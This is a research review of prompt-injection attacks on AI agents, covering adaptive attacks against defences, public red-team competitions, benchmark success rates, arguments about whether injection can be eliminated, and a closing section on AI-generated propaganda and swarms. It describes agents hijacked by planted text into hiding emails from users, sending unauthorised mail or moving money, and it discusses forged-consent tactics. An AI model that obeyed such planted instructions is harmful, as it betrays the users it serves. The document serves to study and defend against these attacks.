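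For each of the 12 defences, the researchers picked the attack method they thought most likely to succeed. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and at least 96% of the time against the two that address jailbreaks. The table covers nine of the other ten.

| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Above 95% |
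| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Scan text for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Scans text for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with the user's request hidden | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

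The tenth defense, Data Sentinel, hides a secret word in a test prompt and checks whether the model can still repeat it, but the attackers got past this check every time.

Static tests had produced much lower success rates. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This favours the humans because it compares the combined results of many people with those of one program.

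Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They also followed each defence's original test where possible, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. Their description of Spotlighting matches delimiting, the weakest of its three versions, so the result may not fully apply to the other two. They did not attack CaMeL or similar designs.

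### What AutoDojo changes

Many of those attacks had a person guiding the search, which makes them hard to repeat. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated the process. AutoDojo keeps the simulated workplaces of AgentDojo and of AgentDyn, the harder test whose tasks require replanning, but replaces the fixed attacks with a model that writes new ones:

1. The program tries some existing attacks on the protected agent and ranks them by how often they succeed.
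2. The attacking model reads the ranking and suggests why some attacks worked better than others.
3. It writes one new attack, based on that diagnosis.
4. The program tests the new attack, adds it to the ranking, and repeats the cycle a small number of times.

An attack's score is the number of different user requests for which it succeeds. This matters because a real attacker plants one text without knowing what each user will ask. AutoDojo's attacker also doesn't know which defence is running, and learns only whether an attack succeeded. Many test attackers know much more than that, but a criminal could find out whether an attack succeeded, for instance by checking whether diverted payments have arrived.

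Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack, but AutoDojo's attacks got past it 28.0% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had reached a 71% success rate against PIGuard, with a better-informed attacker and a different setup.

Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini, but only the rule-based Progent also resisted AutoDojo. Attacks succeeded most often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, without naming an action. A test made up mainly of precise requests will therefore underestimate the risk to people who give open-ended instructions.

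A larger comparison of browser agents also shows how little a static score can reveal. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a test of seven models on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task:

| Model | Original attack succeeded | Some attempt succeeded after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

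Kimi K2 looked safer than Sonnet 5 on the static score, but revised attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 on nearly every task. Part of the increase in attack success comes from having 64 tries instead of one, so the table overstates the effect of revision alone. The extra tries do not explain the reversal in the ranking as easily.

Attack success rates also depend on the attacker's goal. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of tasks when they only had to change the agent's answer, compared with 7.90% when they had to change something in an application. Which figure is relevant therefore depends on whether the concern is, for example, false summaries or stolen money.

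Even an adaptive attacker can miss a weakness by reusing whatever worked before. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique, faking turns in the conversation. They therefore recommend reporting how many different techniques succeeded as well as the overall success rate. Their own tool, AutoPI, succeeded with 31 of 34 catalogued techniques against Qwen3.6-35B, while none of three rival tools succeeded with more than 22. This measure favors AutoPI because the tool works through the same catalogue, but AutoPI also kept its lead when they compared equal numbers of successful attacks.

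### A public competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool, supported by AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. The organizers hid the models' names so that participants would not pick targets by reputation.

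To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep the user from noticing. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. Text planted in a marketing message has to make the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates are much higher when counted by scenario, since at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

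The requirement to hide the attack lowers these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those attempts also met the other conditions needed to count as a successful attack. For Opus 4.5, only about a quarter of the harmful actions met them.

More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between scores on a hard science test and attack success was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance, and a model's developer seemed to matter more. *INFUSE* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 41,824 attack runs on 19 models.

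Dziemian and colleagues also tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that works on the strongest model will thus probably work on many others, but practising on a weak model helps an attacker little against a strong one. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

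### The benchmark built on the competition

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since. From a round in early 2026 with 28 new scenarios, it and its partners built a benchmark of 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic used this benchmark in July 2026 to compare Claude Opus 5 with other models:

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
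|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Muse Spark had the best result of any model from another developer, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. The rates for the two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, were 30.4% and 43.9%. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

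These figures rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For 15 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, for Opus 5 and 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 37.6%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The measured figures were 2.0% and 20.0%. Rounding could explain much of the gap for Opus 5, since 0.2% might stand for anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

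### Why successes cluster

The formula fails because scenarios differ in difficulty. If attacks succeed on 10% of attempts in one scenario and never in nine others, the average success rate is 1% per attempt. If every scenario had that rate, attacks would succeed at least once in about 63% of them within 100 attempts each. In fact, they succeed only in the weak scenario, so the share is 10%.

In general, if scenario *i* has its own probability *p*ᵢ, the expected share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ over all scenarios. When *k* is greater than 1, equal increases in *p*ᵢ raise the result by less and less, so this average is never higher than the formula's result for the average probability. The gap grows as successes become concentrated in fewer scenarios.

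Anthropic's coding test shows the effect more clearly. It uses Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, which gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded, and Shade succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios. If all scenarios had been equally difficult, it would have had about a 67% chance (1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in each, and would have been expected to do so in about 27 of the 40.

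Results were more uneven in the computer-use test, in which the model works with a screen. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same one of the 14 scenarios. If the scenarios had been equally difficult, about nine of them would have had at least one successful attack. In the scenario where attacks did succeed, about 7.5% of attempts worked, so an attacker would need about 13 tries on average.

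A patient attacker therefore gains more by looking for a weak target than by persisting against a well-defended one. A company can also learn little about its own risk from an agent's average score, because its tools and tasks might resemble the one scenario where an attack succeeded or the 13 where none did. A scenario that withstands 200 attempts may also be unsafe. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of succeeding, all 200 would fail about 13% of the time.

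Older models show the same pattern at higher rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate within 100 attempts would have been about 99%. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in a coding test. In a computer-use test without safeguards, attacks on it succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200.

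### Scores of newer models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since July. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The 2.87% of indirect attacks that succeeded can be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% on the Gray Swan benchmark only if both tests used the same attacks.

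In the November tests by Damianakis and Psounis, the fixed AgentDojo template succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5 in four of 97 scenarios. The best of four adaptive attackers, with up to hundreds of attempts at each scenario, succeeded in six. Against Qwen3.6-35B, the best adaptive attacker succeeded in 84.1% of scenarios at the main test's budget. The Haiku result suggests that a model that resists a fixed attack can also resist adaptive ones, at least from these automated attackers. The difference between four and six scenarios is too small to show which attack is better, and the tests did not include human attackers or the largest current models.

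PromptArmor claims that its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was released in October. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in the claim, but if it is true, the other benchmarks can no longer show whether that model's successors improve. Anthropic has already dropped one older benchmark because its models had scored close to the maximum for several releases.

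Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's finding that training Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise planted instructions in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. A test that used only tool results would have shown the improvement but missed the new weakness.

### How far to trust the scores

Most detailed scores come from the models' own developers, who choose which tests to report. The Gray Swan benchmark is more independent than most, because outsiders and government institutes helped build it. Anthropic tested its own models on it without extra safeguards, while other companies' models may have had some, so the comparison, if anything, favours Anthropic's competitors. But after the first competition, Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models so that it could improve them. If companies train on these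 attacks, their later scores may partly reflect practice on similar ones.

Shade's coding attacks were developed against earlier models and then tried on Opus 5, so 0.56% could be too low. A new model may resist attacks tuned to its predecessors but still be vulnerable to attacks tuned to it. The computer-use figures avoid this problem because there the attacker practised directly on the test cases.

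Results also change with the setting, so no single number describes how well a model resists prompt injection. In Anthropic's browser test, which allows ten attempts per scenario, 29.7% of attempts on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded without safeguards, compared with 0.45% in the coding test. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark (5.9% against 2.6% within 15 attempts) but far better in the browser test, at 0.93%.

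Safeguards can also affect the results. In the coding test, adding probes that inspect tool results cut the success rate of attacks against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts, and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded from 13 to four. The figures with safeguards are closer to what users of Anthropic's products experience, while those without matter more to a developer who builds an agent on the bare model. Small differences can be noise. With probes on, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 11 coding scenarios instead of eight, although slightly fewer attempts succeeded overall.

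Most test attackers also know more than real ones. Participants in the Gray Swan competition could see the conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to cause. They could also fail repeatedly without being blocked. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the competition's success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The limit does not cover attackers who build up trust over several messages, which the competition did not allow.

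Real attackers can also make many attempts. At a success rate of 0.2%, a thousand planted messages would produce two successes on average, provided the messages were as good as the benchmark's attacks and nobody noticed the failed ones.

Testing finished products against outside attackers would answer several of these objections. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest in which Gray Swan offers prizes for indirect prompt injections against agents in their deployed form. Several AI developers are funding the contest.

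## Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

In July 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed the falling attack success rates but added that preventing prompt injection "is impossible in the general case". A reader of *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) objected that the paper behind this remark was about jailbreaks and didn't prove the claim. Tests can find working attacks but can't show that none remain, so the case for impossibility rests on three arguments, which differ in how much they rule out.

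### The comparison with SQL injection

Many websites store their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A badly written website builds each command by joining its own text to whatever the visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change the command and read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database then treats the text as a value, even if it contains SQL. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

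Writing for the UK's NCSC in December 2025, David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have a cure like parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and values differently. A model reads everything as one sequence of tokens, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so training, filtering and marking can only make it less likely to mistake data for instructions.

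There is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Developers should assume that an attacker could use planted text to control every tool the model has. They should give a model that reads a stranger's email only the privileges they would give the stranger. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, it may not be a good use for a model.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this reasoning into a theorem. Suppose a detector examines the numbers a model computes for one piece of its input, and has to guess whether that piece came from a trusted source. If both kinds of source are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

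*P* = ½ (1 − *TV*)

*TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of numbers, and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap. At a distance of 0.98, even the best possible detector is wrong 1% of the time.

The overlap is certain for single tokens, because the word "the" starts with the same numbers in a system prompt as in an email. Deeper in the model, a token's numbers also reflect the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there without proving it. Their safety standard is also very strict. It requires that re-encoding the same content never change a decision such as whether to call a tool. A model that became more cautious with encoded text would fail this standard even if no attack had succeeded.

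One objection is that developers can build a separation between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) relies on the software around the model, which often tracks which text is an instruction and which is an email. ASIDE changes the email's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens when processing begins. It groups these numbers into pairs and rotates each pair a quarter turn, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The same word then has different numbers as data and as an instruction, and an attacker can't forge the difference by typing anything.

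Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six small models this way on ordinary examples without attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models with only marker tokens and a prompt that explained them. ASIDE reduced the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test with planted instructions and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

These results weaken the premise that a model must handle commands and data identically. They also show that reliably marking the source of every token isn't enough to eliminate prompt injection, since the models had this information from the start and still followed some planted instructions. A database can store a visitor's text without interpreting it, but a model summarising an email has to use its content, which can influence the rest of the model's behaviour.

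The other objection is that designers can separate commands from data outside the model. CaMeL does this by fixing the tool calls in a program before it fetches the stranger's email, which is close to a parameterised query for agents. Pant and colleagues exempt such designs from their theorem if the outside program, rather than the model, authorises the tool calls. But as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, false data can still corrupt the values that go into those calls. Parameterised queries have the same limit, because they stop a visitor from rewriting a command but not from entering someone else's account number. The limit matters more for an assistant that acts on its user's mail, because it takes many of its facts from other people.

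### Claims an agent cannot check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that prompt injection would remain a problem even if models could separate instructions from data. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under its norms for medicine, for example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply to an agent's actions as well as to information. The table shows these parameters for the stranger's email asking the office manager's assistant for bank statements.

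| Parameter | What it covers | In the stranger's email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request | A stranger posing as the accountant |
| Receiver | Who gets the result | Whoever reads mail at the outside address |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are involved | The firm and the people it pays |
| Information type | What data or action the request is for | Bank statements |
| Transmission principle | The authority that would permit it | The manager's consent, which nobody gave |

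The argument has four steps:

1. Whether the agent should act depends on the true values of these parameters.
2. An attacker can state a false value that would make the action appropriate if it were true.
3. If the agent can't check the claim, it has exactly the same information in the honest case and the fraudulent one.
4. It must therefore act with the same probability in both.

If that probability is *p*, the agent carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An agent that acts 10% of the time would stop nine attacks in ten but also turn away nine honest requests in ten. More training can't lower both error rates, because the agent has no information that distinguishes the two cases.

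Several experiments suggest that current defences handle such claims badly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tried a Llama model hardened with Meta-SecAlign in the paired-email test, where two detectors performed close to chance. When the user had asked only for a summary, the hardened model replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority and 85.1% of the neutral emails, compared with 54.0% and 49.8% for the original Llama. The hardened model was thus more likely to send mail in general, and the false claims again made little difference.

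Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then let an attacking model revise its emails. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an email assistant's system prompt and tried to make the assistant send a reply its user hadn't authorised. In each of 150 scenarios, it made three series of up to 15 attempts, with another model giving feedback on which part of the context the assistant had misjudged. Attacks succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common method was to forge evidence that the user had already agreed.

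Extra attempts account for part of this increase, but not most of it, since the attacker's first email succeeded 61.4% of the time. The emails that worked best against the original target, another copy of Sonnet 4.6, also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates from 63.3% for GPT-5.4 to 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. On the other hand, the attacker only had to get the target to send a reply, which is often harmless. The target also had instructions to act without asking the user whenever it judged an action appropriate.

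The main objection is that an agent can look beyond the message by asking the user, checking a cryptographic signature that proves who sent an email, or consulting the firm's records. The assistant in the experiment could send mail but not search it. An assistant that could search the user's sent mail would often find that the agreement mentioned in a forged message never existed.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their theorem applies only if the agent has the same information in both cases, and that it doesn't prove such a pair of cases exists in every deployment. But they reply that each kind of check covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new claims. If the department head did approve a refund by telephone, there may be no record to find. The theorem would apply equally to a human clerk, so it describes a limit on anyone who must act on unverified claims.

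Clearer permission also removes some of the ambiguity. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's message contained one request the user had authorised and one the user hadn't. GPT-5.4 sent unauthorised mail outside the organisation in 34% of them, and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that all external mail needed approval, the rates fell to zero and 12%.

### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a theorem about wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Every possible prompt *x* has a score *f*(*x*) for how far the model's response departs from safe behaviour, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The wrapper turns *x* into *D*(*x*). Ideally, it would have three properties:

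- It is continuous, meaning that a small enough change to a prompt makes only a small change to the rewrite.
- It preserves utility by leaving every safe prompt unchanged, so *D*(*x*) = *x* whenever *f*(*x*) < τ.
- It is complete, so *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for every prompt.

The theorem also assumes that the score is continuous, that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected (roughly, all in one piece). Under these assumptions, no wrapper can have all three properties.

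For example, suppose the prompts are the points on a line from 0 to 1, each point's score is its position, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave every point below 0.5 unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. These points get closer and closer to 0.5, so a continuous wrapper must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 isn't below the threshold, so the wrapper fails at that point.

A failure exactly at the threshold may be harmless, so Bhatt and colleagues add two stronger results. First, if the score changes at a rate of at most *L* and the wrapper at a rate of at most *K*, a prompt at distance *d* from the failing point still scores at least τ − *LKd* after rewriting. With *L* = 2, *K* = 1 and *d* = 0.01, the wrapper can't bring the score more than 0.02 below the threshold. Second, if the danger rises steeply enough beyond the threshold, a whole region of prompts remains unsafe.

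Computer-checked proofs support these results, but the results apply only to defences that meet the assumptions, and most filters don't. A filter that deletes suspicious emails isn't continuous, because changing one word can decide whether an email arrives whole or disappears. In the example, a discontinuous wrapper that left every point below 0.5 alone and moved all the others to 0 would preserve utility and stop every unsafe prompt. Real filters fall short of this because they misjudge some prompts, which is a different problem from the one in the theorem.

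Real prompts also consist of separate tokens, so one prompt can't change gradually into another. Bhatt and colleagues deal with this by fitting a continuous surface through the real prompts, but the point where the wrapper fails may then lie between them and match no text an attacker could send. They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, which shows that a complete wrapper that preserves safe prompts must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. That happens whenever a filter replaces an attack with harmless text. It makes little difference to the user, although an investigator would need a copy of the original prompt.

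In an experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Bhatt and colleagues scored 82 kinds of prompt and calculated how various wrappers would affect them. One continuous wrapper left 68 unsafe, including all three that the theorem had predicted would stay unsafe. A discontinuous wrapper, which could move prompts further, left none unsafe. The prompts varied in how indirectly they asked for unsafe content and how much they appealed to authority, so the experiment tested jailbreaks rather than planted instructions.

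The theorem does not rule out training, changes to the model's architecture, filters that block text outright, checks on the model's output, combinations of defences, or human review. These include nearly every defence companies now use, so the theorem is the narrowest of the three arguments. Still, it gives developers who rewrite prompts a reason to ensure that the model's behaviour near the threshold is harmless, such as a polite refusal.

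### The case for a different standard

Some people who accept that attacks will always be possible think elimination is the wrong goal. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company aims to make attacks harder and more expensive, until people can trust an agent as they would a capable colleague who knows about security. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI.

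OpenAI developed the comparison in March 2026. A customer service worker who can issue refunds will meet customers who lie about a missing payment, and some of the lies will work. The employer therefore limits refund amounts and uses software to flag suspicious emails, instead of expecting the worker to detect every lie. OpenAI wants similar limits for agents. One of its safeguards checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, and if so, blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent.

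This view fits attacks that look like normal business. In 2025 outside researchers reported an attack email that resembled a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and claimed that the assistant had full authority to process employee records. It worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests. To catch such an email, a scanner has to recognize that the claim is false, often without the facts needed to check it.

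OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits from a standard its products can meet. But the NCSC, a government body, also recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. Its advice differs mainly in warning that models may be unsuitable for some systems.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) write that models are worse than people at using context and judgement, and that resistance will need "fundamental advances in AI science". In their example, which also appears on Schneier on Security, a customer at a drive-through restaurant orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash, which no worker would do. Current models usually resist such crude attacks, but the forged agreements in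 Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment show that they can still misjudge context.

The results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 encouraged those who think falling attack success rates are enough. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, whom Willison quotes, called the model "our least prompt injectable model yet". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlighted a browser test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, but noted that this held only with auto mode on.

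A result of zero is impressive but doesn't rule out risk. If ten attempts could break 2.3% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would contain no breakable ones about 5% of the time. The result also applies to only one product. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, August 2026) describes a researcher's report of an attack that beat auto mode in Anthropic's coding tool about 80% of the time. The model never followed planted instructions, so this wasn't a classic prompt injection, but Willison concluded that agents at risk of attack need a sandbox.

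### What rate is tolerable

In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described a rate of about 1% as still a meaningful risk. Whether a lower rate would be acceptable depends partly on how many agents read the same text. Anthropic points out that one attack on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker choosing a target.

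Suppose a planted page reaches a million agents, and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it. That was the success rate of a single attempt against Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. The page would hijack about 2,000 agents. To keep the expected number below one, each agent's chance of obeying would have to be less than one in a million. A tester would have to see about three million independent attempts fail, with no successes, to establish that with 95% confidence.

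Agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, whereas the millions of people a scam reaches differ in what deceives them. An average success rate of 0.2% could mean that every planted page hijacks 2,000 agents in a million, or that one page in 500 hijacks nearly all of them and the others hijack none. Successful attacks on Opus 5 clustered in a few scenarios, which suggests that the actual pattern is somewhere between these two. An attacker who can test pages in private would publish only the most effective one. Shared weaknesses also help defenders, because one fix can protect every agent, but someone has to notice the attack first.

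A success rate that poses little risk to one user can still produce many hijackings for the company that runs the agents. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 web pages a year, and eight in every million contain planted instructions, the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in a web archive. If 0.2% of those instructions succeed, one user's agent would be hijacked about once in 6,000 years, but a company with a million such users would have about 160 hijackings a year. These figures probably overstate today's danger from ordinary browsing, because most of the planted text in the archive was harmless or crude. They would rise in proportion if attackers planted more pages.

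The harm from those 160 hijackings depends on what the agents can do. If they can only summarise pages, 160 people might read something false, but if they can make payments, those people could lose money. The company could reduce their losses by capping each payment, even if it couldn't reduce the number of hijackings.

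## What language models change about propaganda

A propagandist doesn't need prompt injection, because a model will usually write persuasive text for anyone who asks. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) gave three models 1,000 thesis statements from news articles and asked for propaganda. A detector they trained, which agreed closely with human experts, classed 99% of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those by Llama 3.1. But propagandists could always hire writers, so it is less clear how much these models change.

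### What counts as propaganda

Jose and colleagues use Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell's definition of propaganda as a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, "manipulate cognitions" and direct behaviour as the propagandist wants. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) leaves out manipulation and requires only a deliberate attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour in someone's interest. Neither definition depends on whether the message is true.

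Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the motive of the person who spreads it, and disinformation is false information spread in order to deceive. A fact-checker can refute both, but propaganda can consist entirely of true statements chosen for their effect. Goldstein and colleagues define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to sway an audience. Its message may also be true.

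Ordinary persuasion differs from propaganda mainly in lacking an organised campaign. Spam is unwanted bulk messaging, usually meant to sell something or get a click, and the sender rarely cares what the recipient believes about anything else. Four cases show how well these distinctions apply when the writer uses a language model.

| Case | Is it propaganda? | Is it disinformation? |
|---|---|---|
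| A ministry drafts true statements in support of its policy | Yes, on the broad definition | No |
| A supporter polishes a sincere post | No | No |
| A state outlet machine-translates its articles | Yes, if the originals are | Only if they contain deliberate falsehoods |
| A content farm publishes anything that attracts advertising money | No | Sometimes |

The ministry's case shows how broad the shorter definition is. That definition would even include a notice urging people to get a flu vaccine, which few people would call propaganda. Jowett and O'Donnell's reference to manipulation could exclude the notice, but someone would then have to judge whether it gives readers a fair basis for deciding. Under the shorter definition, calling something propaganda doesn't mean that anyone did anything wrong. The security concern is mostly about campaigns that hide who is speaking or spread deliberate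 falsehoods.

The supporter's post expresses their own opinion, and the model only improves the wording. A party that gave thousands of people machine-written posts to publish as their own would be running a campaign and hiding its role. The model makes the state outlet's articles available to readers of another language at almost no cost, but it isn't what makes them propaganda.

The content farm may publish the same false story as a propagandist and mislead the same readers, but it would publish the opposite story if that brought in more money. Someone who sees only the website may be unable to tell the two apart. A detector has the same difficulty because it analyzes only the text, not the publisher's purpose. When Jose and colleagues asked Llama and Mistral for articles that were not propaganda, their detector still flagged 14.4% of Llama's and 24.5% of Mistral's. It could also miss a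 soberly worded article from a covert campaign.

### The argument for concern

In 2019 OpenAI released its model GPT-2 in stages, and held back the largest version for months because of worries about misuse. That October, the state of Idaho asked the public to comment on a change to Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, and volunteers in a follow-up survey couldn't distinguish them from comments by people. Goldstein and colleagues describe this case in their report, which grew out of a 2021 workshop with 30 experts on AI and disinformation. The concern they and others have raised rests on four premises:

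1. Models cut the cost of producing and running a campaign.
2. That cost used to limit campaigns.
3. Cheaper output reaches more people.
4. Reading it changes what people believe or do.

Goldstein and colleagues identified three limits on existing propaganda campaigns: money and staff, the quality of the messages, and the risk of discovery. Language models could ease all three. One worker could publish more, a foreigner could write like a local, and a thousand accounts could make the same point without the copied text that has often led investigators to campaigns. Goldstein and colleagues also expected hired propaganda firms to gain an advantage and chatbots to argue with people one at a time.

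Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, make a more ambitious version of the argument, which the journal Science published in 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five features:

- The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
- They pursue shared goals but vary their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond.
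- They need little human oversight.
- They can work across several platforms.

Such a swarm could map an online community, join it, try many versions of a message and spread the ones that work. The main danger they describe is false consensus. People reasonably take the agreement of many independent strangers as evidence, but if one operator controls a hundred accounts, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's opinion. A swarm could also harass a journalist with abuse that seems spontaneous and adjusts to each reply.

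Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms and governments respond, and they describe no actual campaign with all five features. Their argument relies less on cheap writing than the earlier one did, because a swarm would also manage accounts, choose targets and test messages. That work has needed people even when the writing was cheap.

### Attention as the limit

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. False stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small, very active group reads most of them, largely because its members distrust institutions or are strong partisans. Producing more false stories would matter only if these readers couldn't already find enough, and there is little sign of that. People also have limited time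 to read, however many articles are published.

They answer the claim about quality in a similar way, since a more convincing false article has no effect on people who never see it. Models can also help reliable news organisations. By their estimate, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for misleading content to gain more overall. This range makes sense if misleading items are a small fraction *s* of what people read. The same percentage increase in both kinds of reading then adds (1 − *s*)/*s* times as much reliable reading as misleading reading, which is 99 times as much if *s* is 1% and 19 times as much if *s* is 5%.

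The calculation compares gains on the two sides, which doesn't quite measure harm. If people read twice as many false stories about an election, a larger increase in accurate reading about other subjects might not help the voters who were misled.

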